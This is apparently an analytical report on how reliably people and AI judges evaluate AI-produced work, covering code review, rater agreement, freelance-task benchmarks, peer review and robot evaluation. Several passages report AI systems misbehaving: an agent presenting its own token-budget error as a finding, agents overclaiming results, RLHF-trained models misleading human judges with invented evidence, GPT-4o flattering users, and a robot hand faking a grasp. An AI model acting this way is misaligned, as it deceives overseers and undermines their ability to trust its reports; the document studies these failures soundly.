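He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. People undo a change only if they notice that something is wrong with it, and they may not notice poor structure or a security hole for years. The AI reviewers may also have caught many of the faults that people would have found, or the company may have let mainly safe changes skip human review. How much human judgment the company needed depends on which of these explanations is right,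 and the logs can't distinguish between them.

### A broader record, with a different response

This company may be unusual, since it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from hundreds of companies that track their engineers' work through the analytics firm Jellyfish. They compared companies before and after they adopted AI coding agents, using companies that adopted the agents later or not at all to estimate what would have happened without them. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, with data up to March 2026. A November update covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers, with data up to August 2026.

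Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the main figures from the update. After companies adopted agents, the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, but the number of finished tasks rose by only 13.7%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and once a reviewer had started, approval took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change.

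These are elapsed times, and a pull request can stay open for two days while its reviewer spends only twenty minutes on it. If people had worked 58.5% longer on each of 35.7% more pull requests, total review labor would have more than doubled. Chen and Stratton estimate that it rose by 43.4%, while coding labor fell by 22.7%. Taken at face value, their estimate means that review labor per pull request rose by only about 6%. Much of the extra delay is therefore probably waiting, including waiting for the author to make corrections. For the same reason, the 20% that He and colleagues found can't be used to estimate how much harder AI-written code is to judge.

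Woodruff's account of the update gives no reversion figures, but the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Two days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it properly, a claim he withdrew after reading the update. Woodruff adds that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures.

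The company that He and colleagues studied responded largely by approving work without comment or skipping human review. The typical Jellyfish customer shifted labor from coding to reviewing and accepted delays. Both responses are consistent with a shortage of careful judgment, which a company can handle by letting the queue grow or letting more work through unread. Neither study found much short-term damage from the response it examined.

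*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers shared code projects at 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the typical rate for those with it was about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level on pull requests without detectable AI use, and to 36% on those with it. Some of the decline may reflect longer code rather than less careful reading.

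*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month it covered, whereas He and colleagues measured a delay. The two studies made different comparisons. He and colleagues adjusted for the author and the size of the change, and measured only the time after a person had started reviewing. *3100 Opinions* compared typical times for all merged changes, including those that nobody reviewed. Early on, more than half of agents' changes got no review, but that share fell to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human changes. Projects skipped review much more often for agents' changes to tests (69%) than for their bug fixes (25%), so reviewers were probably saving their attention for riskier changes.

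AI help hasn't clearly relieved the shortage. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% had used AI for reviewing, but that they had no less trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who hadn't. The tools could still be helping, since developers with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt them. But they also create work, as 89% said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid.

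Hiring more reviewers also has limits. In the Jellyfish data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A newcomer would first have to learn how the code works, much as GDPval's graders had to read the request and reference files before making any comparisons. Learning the code of a large product can take months, and AI agents keep changing it in the meantime.

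## How accurate and consistent the judgments are

Reviewers can be wrong even when they take their time. Researchers usually can't tell how often, because there is no answer key for a floor plan or a research report, so they report how often reviewers agree. Agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but the published percentages make that evidence look stronger than it is.

### From agreement to accuracy

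As the first section explained, two judges who are each right with probability p, and whose mistakes are independent, agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 ± √(2a − 1)) / 2

The experts who compared long research reports agreed about 71% of the time, as did GDPval's professionals on a more generous measure. If two judges choose independently between two options, and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.71 gives p = 0.824 or 0.176, so the agreement rate is the same whether judges are right about 82% of the time or about 18%.

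If two reviewers are equally accurate and make errors independently, 82% agreement on a yes-or-no judgment means each is right either 90% or 10% of the time. People take the higher figure because they assume professionals are right more often than not. That is reasonable for work as a whole, but not for every kind of fault. If each reviewer notices a certain fault one time in ten, they agree on 82% of the work that contains it, nearly always because both missed it.

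Agreement between judges sets an upper limit on their accuracy. When two judges give opposite verdicts on the same work, one of them is wrong. Judges who disagree 29% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 14.5% of the time on average, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85.5%. The usual estimate of 82% is close to that maximum, and agreement sets no lower limit high enough to be reassuring.

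Judges who share mistakes are less accurate than their agreement rate suggests. Suppose one piece of work in five has a fault that every judge misses, and the judges make independent mistakes on the rest. To agree 71% of the time overall, they need to agree on only 64% of the rest. Each judge is then right on about 76% of the rest, and on 61% of all the work.

Adding a third judge doesn't help tell these two cases apart. Among three yes-or-no verdicts, at least two always match, so how often pairs of judges agree determines how often all three do. All three agree 56.5% of the time in both cases. To find out whether judges share a mistake, researchers need some other way of knowing the truth.

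### The Remote Labor Index

Agreement is especially easy to misread when nearly all the work is bad. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, browser games and product designs. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers the client's brief, input files and finished product from a past job. The projects had taken the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

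Evaluators read the brief and looked at the professional's version, then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The AI's version could have a minor flaw if the professional's had a similar one. The team had tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Three evaluators judged each AI version, and the majority view was final.

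Evaluators had up to 20 minutes for each judgment and took 11.4 on average, less than 1% of the average time the work took. GDPval's graders took nearly ten times as long, on shorter tasks. The judgments were quick partly because evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and such flaws were easy to find in the work of 2025's agents. About 36% of their products were incomplete, such as eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and 18% had corrupted files.

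Evaluators passed 2.5% of the projects done by the best agent, Manus. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), which is more than the 94.4% agreement that Mazeika and colleagues report and describe as high reliability. Agreement of 94.4% implies that each evaluator is right about 97% of the time, but someone who rejected every project without opening it would have been right 97.5% of the time.

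The paper gives no kappa and doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the 94.4%. If the figure is the share of pairs of evaluators who gave the same verdict, and each project had three evaluators, then the evaluators split two to one on about 8.4% of projects. Individual evaluators would have voted to pass between 3.6% and 5.3% of projects, depending on how many of the passes were unanimous. Kappa would then be roughly 0.20 to 0.44. The experts on research reports reached 0.43, so the evaluators were probably about as consistent as other people who judge long work, or somewhat less.

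Evaluators also compared pairs of AI products, which took 17.4 minutes on average. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, for a kappa of about 0.36. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Most disagreements were between someone who saw a winner and someone who saw a tie.

The researchers also checked the evaluators' verdicts. They reviewed every pass again, since there were few. Two of them judged 50 random projects themselves to look for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. From this, the researchers conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of rejections were mistaken.

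That limit is loose when passes are so rare. If 5.8% of the rejected work had been good, the best agent's true pass rate would have been about 8%, more than three times the published rate. This is unlikely given the state of most of the products, but 50 projects are too few to rule it out.

### When more of the work is good enough

AI agents have improved a great deal since. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization that built the index with the data company Scale AI, published results for newer models in 2026. Its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that GPT-5.5 passed on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a pass rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

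As the pass rate approaches 50%, evaluators agree by chance much less often. The table shows what would happen if their consistency stayed the same, with a kappa of 0.4 throughout.

| Share of verdicts that are passes | Agreement by chance | Agreement at a kappa of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| 16% | 73.1% | 83.9% |
| 21% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| 41% | 51.6% | 71.0% |

So agreement could fall from 94% to 71% without the evaluators getting any worse. For the same reason, a new agreement figure would be far more informative than the old one. If evaluators still agreed 94.4% of the time at a pass rate of 41%, their kappa would be an excellent 0.88 or so. The Center for AI Safety's update has no new figure, and Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still showed the original 94.4% after adding Fable 5.

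Evaluators' judgments are likely to become slower and less reliable as AI agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that evaluators would agree less often as AI products became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. An evaluator can reject a corrupted file in a minute, but ought to look at every plan in an architectural set before accepting it. In a project to make a 3D model of an engagement ring, Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, and only a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude.

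### Errors planted on purpose

One way to measure how accurately people judge long work is to plant faults in it and count how many they find. Manufacturers test inspectors this way, as medical journals have tested reviewers since the 1990s.

Sara Schroter, Nick Black and colleagues reported the largest such experiment in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper. Some reviewers then had training, which made little difference. The averages for the next two papers were 2.7 and 3.0.

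These numbers may understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list seven more. But reviewers who didn't want to reject the paper had no such reason to stop, and they listed fewer errors than those who rejected it. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers who didn't reject a paper seem to have liked it partly because they had missed its errors.

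William Baxt and colleagues got a similar result in *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), when they sent a made-up paper to about 200 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. Two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that its results didn't support its conclusions.

Using several reviewers helps a journal most with faults that are fairly easy to see. If 60% of reviewers would notice an error, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three will. If only 10% would notice it, the chance is 27%, and the journal would need 22 reviewers to raise it to 90%.

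Planted errors measure whether reviewers find particular faults, but it is harder to establish whether reviewers reach the right overall verdict. The two committees at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, whose 77% agreement Leike praised, disagreed on 23% of papers, so each accepted about 11.5% of papers that the other rejected. Since each committee accepted only about a quarter of papers, a different committee would have rejected close to half of the accepted papers.

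The conference had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence report that reviewers' scores for the accepted papers did not correlate with how often other researchers later cited them, but scores for the rejected papers did. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, since fashionable work gets more of them. But if the conclusion is right, AI agents' work is becoming harder to judge as it improves.

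### Faults that the finished work doesn't show

The reviewers in Schroter's study could have found every error by reading the paper they were reviewing, but an AI agent can also make mistakes that are impossible to detect from its final report.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt without help. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

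*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task that included a pilot experiment testing other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a token budget (the limit on how much a model can write), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented this as a key finding about what the models could do.

A reader who sees only the report would find nothing odd about the failed runs, because AI models do fail to answer questions. A judge who has the logs and thinks to check can find out in a few minutes whether those runs all stopped at the limit.

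A limit on response length can reverse a conclusion. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly when it has room to finish, but its answers are long and the limit cuts off 40% of its runs. If those runs count as wrong, it scores 42%. Model B answers only 55% correctly when it finishes, but its answers are short and the limit cuts off only 5% of its runs, so it scores 52%. A report based on these scores would recommend the worse model, and checking its arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

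When a rubric adds up points for separate criteria, an invalid experiment may take only a few points off a report's score, even though it makes the rest of the report worthless. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% is still a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested an automated reviewer on AI-written research papers and concluded that its scores should not be trusted on their own. Reviewers who could also inspect the artifacts behind a paper, such as its code and results, found three kinds of failure.

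Flattering reports are much easier to see through when the results can be measured. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise," but such a claim does no harm here because the measured improvement can be compared with the human result. Few research projects have either a numerical measure of success or a human result for comparison.

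Epoch AI repeated its work test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, most of which a computer can grade. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor judges. Epoch AI wrote both the tasks and the standard, so some of the lost points may reflect house style, though that can't explain the mistake with the token budget.

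### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Using more judges can make up for their unreliability, depending on what kind of mistakes they make. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right in the two cases from the start of the section, in which any two judges agree 71% of the time.

| Number of judges | All mistakes independent | One item in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
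| 1 | 82% | 61% |
| 3 | 92% | 69% |
| 5 | 96% | 73% |
| A very large number | 100% | 80% |

Independent mistakes, such as those caused by inattention, a hasty reading or a close call, are random errors that cancel out as the number of judges grows. Adding judges doesn't correct a systematic error, which comes from a fault that misleads all of them.

Some errors that look systematic can be made random. Tim Schipper judged eight reports at an AI safety hackathon in September 2026, spending 20 to 30 minutes on each. Before submitting his scores, he ran a short program to compare the first four reports with the last four, and found that his average score for presentation had risen from 2.50 to 3.25 out of 5 (Schipper, *Eight reports, one bar*, 2026). With only eight reports, a difference that size could easily be chance, or the later reports could have been better written. But when he reread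 the first four, he decided he had been too harsh on two of them.

If the judge was getting more lenient, the teams whose reports he read late had an advantage, and scoring more reports in the same order wouldn't have removed it. Having several judges each read in a different random order would have removed most of it, because each report would come early for some and late for others. Organizers can also reduce the effect of a judge's general strictness by giving every team a mix of judges, but this doesn't help with a fault that no judge would recognize.

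AI judges are particularly prone to systematic errors because every copy of a model tends to make the same ones. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the work products in real applications and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of the work by four older systems, about the same share as human judges had passed. Then they tried it on two newer models.

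| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the AI judge passed, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 work. These minimums assume that the judge passed everything people accepted. The researchers think the judge failed because checking these products requires operating professional software, which AI models are still bad at. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model was a crude, untextured block, which a judge could discover only by opening the file.

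The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An error that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their order, so a judge that is too lenient may still be good enough for choosing between systems, though it is not good enough for deciding whether their work is fit to use.

### What training does with a blind spot

Random mistakes do limited harm in training, whether a person or a program makes them. If a judge picks the worse output 18% of the time at random, the better output still wins most comparisons. But if judges reliably prefer a certain kind of bad work, collecting more judgments trains the model to produce it more consistently.

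In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested how accurately people judge the work of language models. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that the first section describes, to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer or program was correct, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the known truth.

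After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people believed them more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were hard to read and still passed the judges' own tests. The researchers had only rewarded the models for output that looked correct and hadn't trained them to deceive anyone.

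Training that makes judges accept more wrong answers can look like progress. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges accept 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 65% overall. If training raises the acceptance of wrong answers to 64% and changes nothing else, judges accept 77% overall. A developer who tracks only the approval rate sees a 12-point improvement, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong has risen from 31% to 42%.

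The models in the experiment were small even for 2024, and judges with more time might have caught more of the mistakes. But judges of long work have little time for the amount they must check. Three minutes for a question about a long passage is generous compared with 11.4 minutes for a product that took a professional 29 hours to make.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's usual tests had looked good and that users who tried the model in advance had liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the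 users' judgment. Asking more users wouldn't have helped, because the flattery was part of what they liked.

OpenAI's testers also suggest how developers can find a mistake that their judges share. Developers need a few judges who have more time or expertise than the usual ones, or who can see the records behind the work. A small number of judgments can be enough. In the example where one item in five fools everyone, agreement between judges alone suggests that a single judge makes about 9 mistakes in 50 verdicts. A better judge who checked the same 50 items thoroughly would find about 20, too many to attribute to chance. But each thorough judgment may take days, and the check works only if the better judge doesn't have the same blind spot.

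## Judging physical results

In 2017, OpenAI had people compare short video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

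More judges wouldn't have helped, because they would all have watched from the same angle, and a hand in front of a ball can look just like a hand around it. A second camera or a pressure sensor in the fingers could have supplied the missing information. Someone who doubts a report on a software project can often check the files, but checking a video of a robot may require running the robot again.

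### The cost of each attempt

Robotics researchers use the word *policy* for the AI model that controls a robot, turning camera images and an instruction into movements. A developer can run a thousand copies of a software agent at once, but a robot arm makes one attempt at a time, at the speed its motors allow, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Motors overheat and parts wear out, so the robot may work less well by the end of a long test. A bad attempt can break the robot or whatever it is handling. Some faults appear only later, such as a joint that looks sound but fails after a year of vibration.

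*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA, a policy released in 2024, with competing policies took more than 2,500 attempts on four robot setups and over 100 hours of human work. That is about 2.4 minutes per attempt for resetting the scene, running the robot and recording the result.

Simple tasks can be quicker to test. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) needed about a minute per attempt, including the reset, for tasks such as picking up a blue block. A person can pick up a block in about two seconds, so the review ratio is around 30, compared with about 0.27 for office work. Nearly all of the minute is spent running the attempt and resetting the scene, since seeing whether the robot has the block takes only a glance.

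### What twenty trials can show

Because attempts are expensive, researchers make few of them. Liao and colleagues put the usual number at under 15 per task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives 20 to 30 attempts as typical for comparing policies, and says this is too few to distinguish the policies with statistical confidence.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, or 70%. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to add two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, which makes the calculation more reliable for small samples. That gives 16 successes in 24 trials, or 66.7%. The margin of error is

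1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 / 24) = 0.189

so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 86%. The robot may fail half the time or only one time in seven. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of trials, at 2.4 minutes each.

| Trials | Successes | 95% interval | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 39% to 89% | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 86% | 48 minutes |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% | 2 hours |
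| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 4 hours |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 16 hours |

Halving the interval takes roughly four times as many trials. Comparing two policies takes even more, because both scores are uncertain. A developer needs about 290 separate trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 70% success rate and an 80% one. At 2.4 minutes per trial, that is about 23 hours of work for one task. The intervals are valid only if every verdict is right and the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the robot will meet.

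### Blind comparisons at seven universities

Robotics labs usually try to make tests comparable by fixing the table, the objects, the lighting and the camera. Other labs find this hard to reproduce, and it limits the test to a few scenes. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, kept conditions the same only within each pair of attempts. Evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm, followed this procedure:

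1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene, using any suitable objects, and writes an instruction.
3. The robot makes an attempt with policy A. The evaluator puts everything back as closely as possible, and the robot makes an attempt with policy B.
4. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for progress, chooses the better policy and explains the choice.

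The evaluators made 612 of these comparisons between seven policies. Atreya and colleagues don't report how long each one took. At 2.4 minutes per attempt, a comparison of two attempts would take about five minutes, and all 612 would take about 50 hours, plus the time to arrange new scenes.

In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. In one of these, both policies put a cup on the table, but one then kept grabbing at it. The evaluator preferred the policy that stopped, although the two had equal progress scores and would also have tied on a pass-or-fail test.

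To turn the choices into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts choices from the gap between two scores. They wanted to allow for the fact that evaluators chose tasks of very different difficulty. Their model sorts tasks into groups and gives each group t a difficulty, τ. Each policy has an overall ability, θ, and an adjustment for each group, ψ. The chance that policy A succeeds on a task from group t is

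q(A,t) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(t) − θ(A) − ψ(A,t)))

Policy A clearly beats policy B when A succeeds and B fails. If ν(t) is the share of tasks in group t, the overall chance of this is

P(A beats B) = Σ ν(t) × q(A,t) × (1 − q(B,t))

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. Nobody labels the tasks. A program estimates which group each comparison probably belongs to, adjusts the other numbers to fit the evaluators' choices, and repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

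The adjustments allow for a policy that is good at picking things up but bad at folding cloth. Suppose there are no adjustments, and policy A has an ability of 1 and policy B an ability of 0. On a task of difficulty 0, A succeeds 73% of the time and B 50%, so A clearly wins 37% of comparisons and B clearly wins 13%. On a task of difficulty 4, both nearly always fail, and the shares of clear wins drop to 4.7% and 1.7%. A still wins 73% of the comparisons that have a clear winner, but there are far fewer of them, so evaluators who choose very hard tasks spend most of their time on comparisons that don't show which policy is better.

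This flexibility increases the risk of fitting noise. With the default of 60 groups, the program has to estimate 420 adjustments for seven policies from 612 comparisons. It therefore penalizes large adjustments.

To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. Paired comparisons gave a ranking closer to the one from all these attempts than a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. But the full ranking came from the same evaluators and tasks as the comparisons, while the conventional test used different tasks. The result is good evidence that developers can get much the same ranking without running every policy on every task, but weaker evidence that the evaluators' judgments were right.

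A ranking also doesn't show whether the best policy is any good. One of the strongest policies in the study moved even when the evaluator told it to do nothing.

### Letting the robot reset and score itself

AutoEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in March 2025, removes the person from most attempts. It needs three things for each task:

- A success detector. A person operates the robot by remote control for under ten minutes to collect about 1,000 images of success and failure. The researchers then train an AI model on them to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?"
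- A reset policy. A person demonstrates about 100 times how to put the scene back, which takes under two hours, and the researchers train a second policy to imitate this.
- Safety checks. Software keeps the arm inside a fixed area, restarts failed motors and calls a person if repeated resets don't work.

Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on five tasks: opening a drawer, closing a drawer, putting a toy eggplant in a sink, putting it in a basket, and folding a cloth. Each policy attempted each task 50 times under AutoEval and 50 times in tests run by people. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.942. The methods sometimes ranked a pair of policies differently, but only when the two policies had similar scores in the human-run tests. Simulation was less dependable. For example, one policy did very badly in a simulation of the sink task but well on the real robot.

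In a 24-hour run, AutoEval made about 850 attempts and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours for the same number of attempts by hand. They therefore claim that AutoEval saves over 99% of human time.

The estimate leaves out setup, which takes one to three hours of human work per task. If setup takes three hours, the saving is about 81% on the first day and reaches 99% after around 27 days of continuous testing. Setup is still well worth the time for a lab that tests the same task for months, but not for a lab that wants to test a hundred tasks ten times each.

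Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 attempts at the sink task in detail. In three, the reset failed and AutoEval wrongly recorded a success. Many others ended in motor failure because the arm had hit something hard. AutoEval reruns these attempts and excludes the failed ones from the score, so a policy that repeatedly slams the arm into the sink could score as well as a gentle one. AutoEval's report to users includes the number of motor restarts, so a careful user would notice.

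The equipment also affected the scores. When the researchers tested one policy repeatedly for about 11 hours, its success rate began to fall after eight hours, which they attribute to overheating motors. AutoEval now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours. Without the pauses, the last policy a lab tested could look worse than it was.

### Choosing which trials to run

Liao and colleagues tried to get more information from each attempt. A robot that can pick up a block in one place may fail when someone moves the block, raises the table or turns the camera. The team varied these conditions in three tasks, with 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. After leaving out impossible arrangements, such as blocks beyond the arm's reach, they ran all 2,331 remaining combinations by hand. At a minute each, this took about 39 hours.

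They then asked how well a developer limited to 100 trials per task could have predicted those results. The developer runs 30 trials under randomly chosen conditions, then fits a statistical model that predicts the robot's score under all other conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction. The developer uses the model to find the condition where another trial would be most informative, runs that trial, and repeats the process. Scores include partial credit. In the block task, for instance, the robot earns half a point for getting within 10 centimeters of the block and two points for grasping it.

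Choosing trials this way typically gave predictions as accurate as the best from 100 random trials, with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The predictions also showed that the policy was most sensitive to the object's position, less so to the camera's, and least to the table's height.

Fewer trials may not mean less work, though. Liao and colleagues looked up the results of the chosen trials in the full set, so they never had to rearrange the equipment in the order the model chose. A developer who draws 100 random conditions in advance can sort them by table height and camera position and make only eight changes between the nine combinations, but one who waits for the model to choose can't sort the later trials.

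If each change of table or camera adds a minute, the sorted random test takes 108 minutes, including eight for changes. If using the model to choose conditions cuts the test to 70 trials but changes the combination after most of the last 40, the test takes about 114 minutes. Using the model this way should help most when attempts are slow or risky and conditions are easy to change.

### AI judges for robots

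AutoEval's detector only has to recognize success in a scene it has seen in hundreds of images, but developers would like a judge that works on any robot and any task. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 AI models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections, scoring them against the verdicts that came with each collection. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 0.50.

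The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Five models that other researchers had built to detect robot failures scored lower than nearly all the general-purpose ones. The results depended heavily on what a judge had to see. The best models did well when failure meant that the wrong object had moved. But none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts fit together, and a peg that stops just short of its hole looks almost the same as one that goes in.

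When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to assume success, and letting them reason for longer didn't help. Zooming in on the relevant part of the picture corrected 223 of Gemini's verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, raising its accuracy by about two percentage points. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well detect more. But in the hardest cases, as with the 2017 hand, the camera may not have recorded the evidence needed to judge the result. Four of the collections include force or sound recordings, which the tests didn't use.

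*TOPReward* (2026) reports a much better result, using a general-purpose model's confidence that a robot has finished as a score. On 279 attempts, the score ranked a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time. It is easier to do well on that measure than on balanced accuracy, because it doesn't require a cutoff between success and failure. All the attempts also came from one collection. A real robot trained with these scores to put a toy car in a box got 3 out of 10, compared with 2 for ordinary training. With ten trials, that difference could easily be chance.

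An AI judge's mistakes also increase the number of attempts a developer needs. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 RoboArena videos, half of them successes, and found that they agreed on 78. GPT-5 rejected 90% of the failures but accepted only 66% of the successes. At those rates, a policy that actually succeeds 70% of the time would appear to succeed 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.10), and one that succeeds 30% of the time would appear to succeed 27% of the time. The gap between the two policies shrinks from 40 points to 22, so a developer would need roughly three times as many attempts to detect it. The extra attempts may be acceptable if the robot resets itself, but not if a person has to be present for each one.

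Errors matter more when the verdict is a training reward, because training can exploit an imperfect check. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) trained a real robot arm to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. An AI detector replaced the person who normally presses a key whenever the robot succeeds. The robot's success rate rose steadily, and people had to step in less and less often. With a rival detector that had trouble telling near misses from successes, people had to keep stepping in and the robot didn't reliably improve.

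Researchers mostly check these judges against people. *SafeStage* (2026) compared automatic safety verdicts with human ones on 240 rendered videos of robots. The automatic checks flagged 98.8% of the attempts that people considered unsafe, and people agreed with 95.8% of the flags. *SafeStage* doesn't treat the human verdicts as the truth, since brief contacts and narrow misses can be hard to see on video, so some of the disagreements may be human errors.

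### Inspectors and surgeons

Factories have employed people to judge physical objects for over a century, and inspectors can usually pick the objects up and turn them over. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (Judi See, 2015), 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons program examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the 80% that See gives as the industry average, but also rejected 35% of the good ones.

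That is a balanced accuracy of 0.75, slightly below Gemini's score on robot videos. The tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but trained people clearly make many mistakes too, even with the object in front of them. In a batch of 1,000 parts with 20 defective ones, inspectors with these error rates would catch 17, miss three, and throw away 343 good parts.

Surgery is a better test of whether people can judge a skilled physical process, because hospitals record what happens to patients afterwards. In 2013, John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit a video of a stomach bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each edited video for skill, as *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes. The researchers compared the ratings with complication rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The complication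 rate was 5.2% for patients of the top-rated quarter of surgeons and 14.5% for patients of the bottom quarter.

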